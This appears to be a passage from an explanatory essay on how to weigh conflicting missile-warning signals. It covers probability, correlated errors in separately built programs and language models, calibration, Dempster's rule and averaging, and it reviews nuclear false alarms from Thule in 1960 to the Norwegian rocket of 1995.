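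An adversary could exploit either rule. If both programs have to warn, an attacker can suppress the alarm by blinding or deceiving only one of them, even if the other warns correctly. If one warning is enough, an attacker can cause a false alarm by fooling one program. It could repeat this until crews stopped responding or commanders raised the alarm threshold, and then attack. A third party could also use a false alarm to try to make two rivals fight each other.

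Bayes' rule can also mislead an officer who forgets that an attacker can choose when a machine fails. The 1 per cent miss rate applies to attacks in which nobody tries to blind the sensors. Suppose an attacker would have an even chance of disabling the second program before attacking. The probability of silence during an attack is then about 50 per cent, so silence is much weaker evidence against one. In the crisis, one alarm and one silence would give a 33 per cent chance of attack instead of 1 per cent.

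A third program allows a compromise. If an alarm requires warnings from at least two of the three, the system misses 0.03 per cent of attacks and gives false alarms on 0.0003 per cent of other occasions. Both rates are lower than a single program's, but again only if the programs' errors are independent.

### Do separately built systems fail separately?

Software engineers have used the same idea, called N-version programming, since 1978. Several teams write programs from one specification, and the system accepts the majority's output. This was expensive, so it was mostly limited to safety-critical work, but according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs so cheap to write.

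The best-known test of the idea used a missile-defence problem. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs without discussing them with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, decide whether they came from a threat and signal whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

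Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 cases of shared failure.

Copying does not explain this, because the shared faults that the researchers first examined all involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, the programs had to check whether three radar echoes lay on a straight line. Three points are in line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs.

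The students' inexperience probably doesn't fully explain the shared faults, because the most experienced programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that also had several faults in common with others. Advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misstating its methods and findings. The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may deliver less reliability than the theory predicts. A vote among all 27 programs would have been right every time, since no more than eight ever failed together, but a defence ministry is unlikely to buy that many warning systems.

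The paper also describes how engineers handled disagreements between programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. Both designs need a safe state to fall back on. Missile warning has no fallback that simple, because waiting may be dangerous if the attack is real.

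#### Language models make the same mistakes

Evidence suggests that language models from different companies are not independent advisers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of test results and 71 on another, and found that models often chose the same wrong answer. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22 per cent of questions, and on those they gave the same answer 99.9 per cent of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so a ministry that buys the two best models may find that they make very similar mistakes.

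Forecasting resembles strategic warning more than answering exam questions does. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave probabilities for 568 events. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the errors rise and fall in perfect step. If the three models are about equally accurate, averaging their forecasts removes about as much error as averaging those of 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is rough because the human figures come from an earlier study and some events surprise everybody. GPT-4o is also now an old model. Still, the correlation stayed just as high after the researchers removed questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data.

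Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models and took the majority's answer, which was right 84.3 per cent of the time. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting did not show which one. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

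None of these studies tested a military warning system, and their percentages would not carry over to one. They do show that having different suppliers is weak evidence of independence. This finding strengthens the case for dual phenomenology, though the benefit shrinks if one company's software processes the data from both sensors.

### What "90 per cent confident" means

The programs in the example only sounded an alarm or stayed silent, but real ones often attach a percentage to their warnings. That percentage is useful only if somebody has checked its calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the program is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on nine out of ten days for which she gives a 90 per cent chance. Two programs can both report 90 per cent confidence when one has been right nine times out of ten at that level and the other only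 six. When calibration differs like this, it makes little sense to average the programs' percentages or trust the higher one.

A percentage may also have the wrong base rate built in. Suppose the developers of the satellite program in the invented case trained it on equal numbers of missiles and harmless flashes. Its 87 per cent then represents odds of 87 to 13, or a likelihood ratio of about 6.7. If the program works on the Space Force's mix of 1,200 false alarms to every real event, the same output means about a 0.6 per cent chance that the flash was a missile of any kind. If another supplier had corrected for how rare missiles are, 87 per cent could mean an 87 per cent chance, as an officer would naturally assume, and she couldn't tell from the number on her screen which meaning applied.

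Developers can correct this kind of error if they have enough real outcomes to compare with the program's past scores, which is possible for false alarms and test launches but not for nuclear attacks. Their own impressions are a poor substitute. When Knight and Leveson asked their programmers to estimate how reliable their programs were, at least 15 of the 21 who answered guessed too low. One estimated 75 per cent for a program that was right at least 99 per cent of the time. A language model's stated confidence also needs checking against real outcomes, because the percentage is generated text and not necessarily a measured success rate.

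"Confidence" can also mean how firmly an analyst can stand behind a probability estimate, rather than the probability itself. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser separate the two in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2014), and note that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define confidence. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can be very confident that the chance of heads is 50 per cent. Someone who knows nothing about a foreign leader's plans might also say 50 per cent, but change that estimate completely after one phone call. So an officer who receives "90 per cent confident" from a sensor program and "high confidence" from an intelligence agency can't assume that the two phrases mean the same thing.

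### How near-total disagreement can become certainty

Bayes' rule needs a base rate and likelihood ratios, and both may be unknown. The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed an alternative in the 1960s and 1970s that allows part of a source's belief to stay uncommitted, and engineers often use it for sensor fusion. A thermal program might assign a weight of 0.6 to "missile" and 0.4 to "missile, debris or aircraft". The 0.4 means "don't know", rather than a 40 per cent chance that the object is something else. The belief in a missile is 0.6, and the plausibility of a missile is 1 because none of the evidence counts against one.

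To combine two sources, software multiplies each weight from one by each weight from the other. It assigns each product to whatever the two claims have in common, so "missile" and "missile or debris" together support "missile". If the two claims have nothing in common, the software discards the product. It then scales up what remains so that the weights add up to 1:

combined weight of a claim = sum of the products that support it ÷ (1 − K)

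K is the total that the software discarded, and it measures how much the sources conflict. The method handles a blind sensor well, because a radar that cannot yet detect the missile puts all its weight on "don't know" and leaves the satellite's assessment unchanged.

Problems arise when sources conflict strongly. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed this with an example of two doctors' diagnoses, and R Project's *Zadeh Example* works through it in statistical software. Here are the same numbers applied to two warning programs.

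| | Missile | Debris | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Second program | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Combined by Dempster's rule | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both programs gave debris a very low chance, yet combining their answers makes it certain. Debris is the only answer that neither program ruled out, so multiplying their figures leaves only its product, 0.0001. The software discards the other 0.9999 and scales 0.0001 up to 1. The result would be the same if each program had given debris one chance in a million. An officer who saw only the final figure would think the programs had established that it was debris.

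Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. Each program gave the other's preferred answer a weight of exactly zero, which means treating that answer as impossible. If each instead gives it 0.01 and lowers its own preferred answer to 0.98, the combined weight of debris falls from 100 per cent to 0.5, and missile and aircraft get almost 50 per cent each. Bayes' rule would also produce nonsense if possible answers were wrongly treated as impossible. The researcher Rolf Haenni made the related argument in 2005 that the example models the situation badly. R Project follows this up by treating each doctor as having considered only two of the three diseases, and gets odds of about 50 to 1 that the patient has one of the two diseases that the doctors favoured.

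*DSmT*, which promotes a rival rule, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original problem open. That is true, but a designer who knows about the problem can build the modified version. A more practical difficulty, raised in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, is that users can check the level of conflict before trusting the result but have no theory for deciding in advance how much conflict is too much.

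Researchers also disagree about when the rule applies. Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, would not combine two sources if one supports a possibility that the other excludes, which rules out the combination in the table above. Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, allows it as long as both sources leave open at least one possibility in common, which here is debris. Wilson shows that a few fairly natural assumptions lead only to Dempster's rule, but acknowledges a common criticism that it can be hard to know when evidence is independent.

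Zadeh and Ralescu's stricter condition seems safer for a warning centre. If a program does not merge two incompatible reports, the officer at least learns that something is wrong. Software that does use Dempster's rule should display K next to the result, which in this example would be 0.9999.

### When is the average right?

A simpler method is to average the probabilities. In spring 2011, American officials had to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014) that the leader of the CIA team put the chance at 95 per cent, while the agency's deputy director of intelligence, Michael Morell, put it at 60. Most people in the discussion said about 80 per cent, but some said 40 or even 30. President Obama complained that these estimates gave him "not more certainty but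 more confusion", and reportedly concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the president could have condensed the range into one number. If one urn has 40 red marbles in 100 and another has 80, someone who picks an urn blindly and then draws a marble has a 60 per cent chance of getting red. Likewise, if estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent are equally credible and rest on the same evidence, the right figure is their average, 69 per cent. A president who trusts some advisers more should give their estimates more weight. The lowest estimate came from a "red team" told to argue against the evidence, so Friedman and Zeckhauser would give it less weight. In their view, Obama's 50/50 implicitly gave the low estimates too much influence.

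The economist John Kay disputes that reading in *The Point Of Probabilities*. He argues that the president was recognising that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not calculating odds. Kay has a point about what a leader may mean by "50/50", but the president still had to choose, and ordering a raid only makes sense if the chance of success seems high enough. A single figure with the reasons behind it would have helped him more than four figures with no guidance on how to weigh them.

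Averaging was reasonable because, as Morell said, the analysts were "all looking at the same things". Averaging can mislead badly when sources hold different evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start with a 5 per cent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that the country is secretly importing weapons and raises her estimate to 30 per cent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises his to 40. The average is 35 per cent, but someone who knew both facts should be more worried than either analyst. If the two facts are independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives 84 per cent.

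The same is true of the two warning programs. Each alarm gives a 1 per cent chance of attack, and the average of the two estimates is still 1 per cent, whereas two independent alarms justify an estimate of 91 per cent. Two programs that process the same satellite images are more like the Abbottabad analysts, and averaging their estimates is a sensible start. Programs that use separate sensors are more like the second pair, and the officer should multiply their likelihood ratios. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between, so she needs to know where each output came from before she can combine them.

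### How probable is probable enough?

Deciding how to respond to a warning requires comparing the possible outcomes as well as estimating the probability of an attack. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against mixing the two, because analysts who want to be cautious tend to shift their probabilities when they should be comparing outcomes. An analyst who doubles the estimated chance of an attack "to be safe" has made part of the commander's decision without the commander knowing.

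The point at which action makes sense follows from two costs. Let F be the extra harm from acting when there is no attack, and M the extra harm from failing to act when there is one. If the probability of attack is p, the expected harm of acting is (1 − p) × F and the expected harm of not acting is p × M. Acting is better when the second is larger, which happens when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a soldier would lose one unit by taking shelter needlessly and 1,000 by staying in the open during an attack, taking shelter is justified once the probability of attack exceeds about 0.1 per cent. One alarm is enough to pass that threshold, even in calm times. If launching nuclear weapons on a false alarm would be 100 times worse than failing to launch during a real attack, the threshold for launching is 99 per cent. No combination of alarms in the example reaches it in calm times. In the crisis, two alarms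 with independent errors raise the probability to 99.9 per cent, which is above the threshold, but two alarms from programs that share half of their false alarms raise it to only 66 per cent.

M includes only what launching early would have saved, such as land-based missiles that the attack would otherwise destroy. It does not include every death in the attack, because a launch on warning does not stop the missiles already on their way. A state that could still retaliate later from submarines loses less by waiting, so its threshold should be higher.

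The formula also assumes that the decision must be made now. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that analysts describe their confidence in an estimate by its "responsiveness", or how much new information might change it. An estimate of 50 per cent after one satellite alarm is highly responsive if a radar will soon be able to detect the missile. In the example, the second answer would move the estimate to either 99.9 per cent or 1 per cent, which is a strong reason to wait unless the harm from waiting would outweigh the benefit of the answer.

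No state knows these inputs well. There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so a base rate such as 1 in 1,000 is a judgement about the adversary. Detection rates come from tests and simulations, in which nobody is trying to destroy the sensors. Leaders must also weigh the harm of a mistaken nuclear war against the harm of a weaker response to a real attack, and they may not agree on the answer or want to write it down.

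False-alarm rates are easier to measure, but only for one system at a time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two systems raise a false alarm together less than once in a million events, a state would need about 3 million events without a joint false alarm. At the Space Force's reported 6,500 potential missile events a month, that would take 38 years, during which suppliers would replace the software many times. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, written for NASA, Butler and Finelli similarly concluded that testing could not practically confirm the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. They also found that experiments could not justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently, and that the other arguments for this assumption were too weak for it to be taken for granted. In the invented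 crisis, the assumption alone accounts for the difference between an estimate of 66 per cent and one of 99.9 per cent.

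## How were the nuclear false alarms of 1960 to 1995 resolved?

The officers who faced false alarms of nuclear attack during and after the Cold War looked for another source that should have detected the same missiles, and they asked whether the reported attack made sense. They did not calculate likelihood ratios. None of the five best-known cases involved AI. In most of them one machine was wrong while other sources showed no attack, so they are only a partial guide to handling conflicting results from two modern programs.

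The evidence is also uneven. Secret memoranda, a Senate report and an audit describe the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, and most of this material is now public. Historians know the Soviet alarm of 1983 mainly from the memories of the people involved, and the Russian government appears never to have published an inquiry into the alarm of 1995.

### Thule, October 1960

On 5 October 1960, the US Air Force's first long-range missile-warning radar, newly in service at Thule in Greenland, gave warning of a missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the radar had picked up echoes from the moon, and officers quickly realized that the warning was false.

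They had little to check the warning against. The sister radars in Alaska and England were not yet working, and infrared warning satellites did not enter regular service until about a decade later. In the usual account, the best evidence came from Roy Slemon, the Canadian deputy commander of NORAD, who asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York for a United Nations meeting. A Soviet attack on North America while he was there would have made little sense.

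A radar pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return, but only a few hundredths of a second to return from a missile a few thousand kilometres away. The equipment apparently matched the late echoes to newer pulses, and so placed the moon much too close. Nobody had prepared the computer for moonrise, even though it is a routine event. Engineers then changed the system to reject lunar echoes.

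### How often the American system raised alarms

By the late 1970s, the United States had infrared satellites and several more radars, and officers followed a set procedure for doubtful reports. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of an investigation for the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes three levels of conference call. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the command posts compared their data. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

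| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Duty officers therefore considered a possible threat to North America about once every four days for a year and a half, and none was an attack. The counts leave out some failures because, before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of cases in which a computer or communications link sent false data. Its spokesmen guessed that this happened two or three times a year.

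There were probably four threat assessment conferences, though the sources disagree on this number too. The General Accounting Office's audit for Congress, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980. But a White House memorandum from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places the alarm below the level of a threat assessment.

William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, left notes on several of the less famous alarms. In June 1978, a computer error in a radar system called PARCS led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference. Odom (1978) explained in *Daily Report Item* that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start, because PARCS comes late in the warning sequence. Other sensors should have detected real missiles first.

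In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski about a false alarm that had woken him by telephone at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. One of three west coast radars had reported with "high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The Pentagon duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. The object turned out to be a spent rocket about to fall out of orbit. Odom noted that his staff could have reached the president instantly, but would have had only uncertain data to give him.

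The alarm of 15 March 1980 was different because the missiles were real. A Soviet submarine force fired four from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980) recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had detected and classified the launch correctly, so officers only had to work out where that missile was going.

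### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's count. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon, its alternate command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the apparent attack had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos.

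The agreement between the screens was not evidence of an attack, because they all took the false data from the same NORAD computer. A second set of lines, which ran directly from some of the sensors to the command posts, exposed the error. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained this to Carter in a report that Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed readings that were inconsistent with a real mass attack. The infrared satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working normally and had found no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200.

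Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. Either way, the assessment came too late to prevent a reaction. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard.

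Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces reacted too. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews going to their aircraft. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, also reports that bomber and missile forces were on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. His account is the better evidence because he gave it in secret within two weeks of the false alarm, though he was also defending a system he was responsible for.

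Software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow crossed into the live warning display, according to the National Security Archive, although newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD could not reproduce the failure, and four months later its commander still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. After the alarm it got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to GAO. The centre did not start work until September 1980, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) shows that verification testing had brought more false events by March 1980.

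### Different screens at different headquarters, June 1980

The alarm of 3 June 1980 is the closest historical match to warning systems that contradict each other. The command posts used the same sensors, but their screens showed different attacks, and NORAD's showed none. The timetable below comes from *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum that Brown sent Carter within days, with a few details from Hart and Goldwater. The first false figure appeared at about 2.26 in the morning.

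| Minutes after the first false figure | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two missiles from submarines, and within seconds 200. Other command posts show none |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern warning radars |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles. The duty officer calls a missile display conference |
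| Soon after | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already. The duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference, and NORAD reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC's officers had telephoned NORAD soon after the first figures appeared, and NORAD's staff told them that they had no sign of a launch. The false figures came from a device that turned the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent these messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos, at random, in different messages to different places. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed a false missile. NORAD also had no display of its outgoing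 messages, so its staff could not see that their own equipment was sending the false warnings.

Hart and Goldwater found that in June 1980 officers at every post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons. The sensors had detected no missiles, the figures did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the figures differed significantly between posts. They differed because the error arose during the distribution of results from NORAD's computer. In November 1979, false data had entered before distribution, so every screen agreed. Comparing figures between headquarters is therefore a good way to find a fault in the links between them, but it cannot find one in the computer they share.

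Even a quick diagnosis did not prevent confusion. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But standing procedures also required an airborne command post in the Pacific to prepare for take-off when such a conference was called. The command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack and stayed up for several hours, which was one of the most visible military moves of the incident.

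The same fault had appeared for six seconds on 28 May, too briefly for anyone to act on it. It came back on the afternoon of 6 June. Hart and Goldwater wrote that NORAD was running its system in the same configuration as on 3 June to make the error recur, and it did. False missiles appeared on the live screens at SAC and the Pentagon, and bomber crews started their engines again. According to Brown's memorandum, technicians had installed a software change to catch the error, but it failed. This time NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the figures, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. A new secure telephone line may have helped. The command posts had set it up permanently after the first alarm so that people could override false computer reports faster, according to the fact summary in Brzezinski (1980), in *Missile Warning Incident*.

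#### What NORAD and SAC changed

NORAD made several lasting changes. It replaced the line-test message with one that did not look like an attack report, added software to check that each message matched its source, and gave its staff a display of what the other posts were receiving. According to GAO, NORAD's commander also had to release every outgoing warning message. SAC changed its rule that the duty officer had to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's figures with data directly from the sensors first.

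Contractors blamed a 46-cent chip, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again, so the cause was less certain than the famous story suggests. In 1985, GAO reported that false events had continued after the repairs and that NORAD's computers and those at other command posts still did not process data identically. Two headquarters could therefore show different results even when no part was broken.

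### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel and engineer, was on duty at a Soviet satellite warning centre south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. The computer reported that a missile had taken off from a base in the United States, and gave the report its highest level of reliability. It then reported four more missiles. Soviet leaders might have had less than half an hour before any missiles landed.

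Petrov had little independent evidence. He told the BBC in 2013 that colleagues who studied the satellite data separately had registered no missiles, but that under the rules he was supposed to rely on the computer. Ground radars could not yet help, because real missiles would still have been below their horizon, as in the invented case. He recalled that no rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that every second of delay left the leadership less time. He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. He was not certain that he was right until no missiles arrived.

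Petrov's best-known reason for judging the alarm false was the number of missiles. He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds, because five would do limited damage and leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate with almost everything it had. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and he did not trust it. The lack of confirmation also influenced his judgement.

The small number of missiles Petrov saw was good evidence against a deliberate all-out attack, but it did little to exclude an accidental launch, an order from a rogue commander or a small strike aimed at the Soviet leadership. A faulty system might also have detected only the first few missiles of many. Petrov's reasoning worked because the false alarm happened to show an implausibly small attack. An officer who applied the same test to NORAD's screens in November 1979 would have found an attack of the expected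 size. Officers could tell that alarm was false because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, but Petrov had no equivalent evidence.

Soviet investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting from high clouds. The satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket's hot plume would stand out against the darkness of space. For a short time, the sun, the clouds and a satellite lined up. Engineers revised the software, and the Soviet Union later added satellites in a different orbit, which gave it a second viewing angle. Petrov's superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm, which gives other officers less incentive to act on their doubts about a machine.

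### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian radar detected the rocket, which resembled a missile launched from an American submarine. Even a single missile was alarming because Russian planners had long feared that an attack might begin with one exploding high above the country to blind radars and disrupt communications before the main strike.

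As with the Soviet exercise in March 1980, the 1995 Norwegian rocket launch was real but misclassified. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, which would have settled the question, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm went up the chain to President Boris Yeltsin, who announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers tracked the rocket until they could tell that it would land far from Russia. The flight lasted about 24 minutes, and they appear to have ruled out a threat well before it ended.

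Geoffrey Forden, a physicist who has studied several of these alarms, has argued that Russia's satellites helped because they were monitoring the American missile fields and detected no launch there. That evidence could not identify the rocket, but it made a large attack seem much less likely. Russia reportedly tightened its handling of launch notices afterwards.

| Case | What the machine reported | What contradicted it or was silent | Who compared them, and how long it took | Cause | What changed |
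|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | A missile attack on North America | No second radar existed. Khrushchev was in New York | NORAD officers, quickly; the exact time is unclear | Radar echoes from the moon | The system rejected lunar echoes |
| NORAD, 1979 | A mass attack, on the screens of every main command post | Satellites and radars worked normally and found nothing | Duty officers at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon, in six to eight minutes | Test data on the live system | A separate test centre |
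| NORAD, June 1980 | Varying numbers of missiles at SAC and the Pentagon | Sensors found nothing, NORAD's screen was clear and the other screens did not match | Duty officers, within minutes; the alerts lasted 33 and 17 minutes | Probably a faulty chip in a message device | New test messages, a display of outgoing data and a comparison with the sensors |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Five missiles from the United States | Colleagues found no missiles. Radars could not yet have detected any | Petrov, in minutes, before radar could confirm his judgement | Sunlight on high clouds | New software and later a second viewing angle |
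| Russia, 1995 | One missile, possibly from a submarine | The flight path led away from Russia. Norway's notice had not arrived | Russian warning officers and commanders, within the 24-minute flight | A research rocket | Better handling of launch notices |

### How close did these cases come to war?

Petrov, the officer who doubted the 1983 alarm, could not launch anything. His task was to pass an assessment to people who would then have had to convince the Soviet Union's military and political leaders. The popular account, in which one sceptical man saved the world, therefore overstates his role. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) gives the plainest version of that account, in which only a doubting officer stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles.

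Pavel Podvig, a physicist who has written much of the history of Soviet nuclear forces, doubts that a different report from Petrov would have led to a launch. He argues that the satellites were only one layer of the warning system and that Soviet commanders would have looked for further confirmation before firing. Bruce Blair, whose timetable for an American launch appeared earlier, was more worried. He described the Soviet command system of 1983 as geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly.

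Podvig's reading seems more likely for this alarm. Five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal, so the leaders would have lost little by waiting for the radars, which would have detected no missiles. Petrov's judgement still mattered, because without it frightened leaders might have believed for several minutes that an attack was under way, and nobody can say what they would have done in that time.

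Yeltsin's use of his nuclear briefcase in 1995 is weak evidence that Russia was close to launching. He announced it himself during an unpopular war in Chechnya, when he had reason to want to look in command. A single rocket heading away from Russia also gave him no good reason to fire.

American officials differed over how dangerous their own alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. They considered starting the bombers' engines a sensible precaution, with many further steps under senior control before any bomber could attack. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be right, because bombers can start their engines too soon and still be far from going to war. Brown's private tone fell between the two. He told Carter that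 he considered the situation "very serious" and had less confidence in the computers, but that the safeguards would prevent any offensive action based on false information. He also wanted as little publicity as possible while the Pentagon fixed the problem.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticisms the National Security Archive summarises, thought this confidence misplaced, because the same alarms might have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. He also argued that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual than to admit they had designed parts of the system badly. The refusal to pay for a test computer before November 1979 supports this second argument. Blair criticised the policy, arguing that adding the option of launching during an attack to American war plans weakened the older safeguard of waiting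 for confirmation that an attack was really happening.

Odom shared some of that concern from inside the White House. In autumn 1979, according to the National Security Archive (2019), he argued against launching missiles quickly on electronic warnings because he did not think the warning systems were good enough. In June 1980, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he called for an investigation from outside the military. He also wanted forces and commanders that could survive a large attack, so that a president could choose when to respond rather than having to do so within NORAD's five or ten minutes.

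#### Brzezinski's telephone call

One story suggests that doubts at the warning centres did not always reach the people above them. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed the United States would have to hit back. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say other warning systems had found no launches.

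Gates dated this to November 1979, but Kimball moved it to 3 June 1980 on the basis of newly released documents. The figures fit June better, because the fault that night replaced zeros with twos, and 2,200 contains only those two digits. The hour also fits, since the June alarm began at 2.26. If Kimball is right, Brzezinski was preparing for retaliation because the number had reached him before the doubts of the duty officers, who by Brown's account had thought the alarm probably false from the beginning.

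### What the surviving cases cannot show

Human judgement helped resolve these alarms, but it needed evidence. The Americans could dismiss the alarms of 1979 and 1980 within minutes because engineers had given them data that bypassed the faulty computer. Brown credited the backup lines as well as the people. People had also helped cause some of the alarms, by testing software on a live system and by failing to pass on Norway's letter.

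More fundamentally, researchers can study only the false alarms that did not lead to nuclear war, since such a war might have left no archives and few historians. Every known case ended well, but that would be expected whether the safeguards were excellent or the world was lucky. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has made the related argument that people who look back on such crises tend to mistake luck for control.

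Having many cases does not remove this problem, even for the alarms with good records. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences on possible threats in 18 months, and none led to a mistaken missile attack conference. If each conference had the same independent risk of failure, the failure rate could still have been as high as about 2 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence), or roughly two failures a year at that pace. The true rate was probably far lower, but most of these events were much easier to judge than the alarm of November 1979.

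There were also no real attacks among the cases. Every officer who doubted a warning was right, but anyone who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right too. The cases therefore provide evidence about how people handle false alarms but none about whether they would miss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater raised this problem when they asked whether crews busy tracing stray data could have recognised a real attack that followed it. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real warning.

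### How politics affected the reading of an alarm

Officers judged most of these alarms in relatively calm conditions. The Union of Concerned Scientists mentions low political tension as a reason for scepticism in November 1979. Khrushchev's presence in New York made the Thule alarm implausible, and relations between Russia and the West were fairly good in 1995. It was sensible to doubt the warnings when an attack was unlikely, but the same warnings might reasonably have worried the same officers much more during a confrontation.

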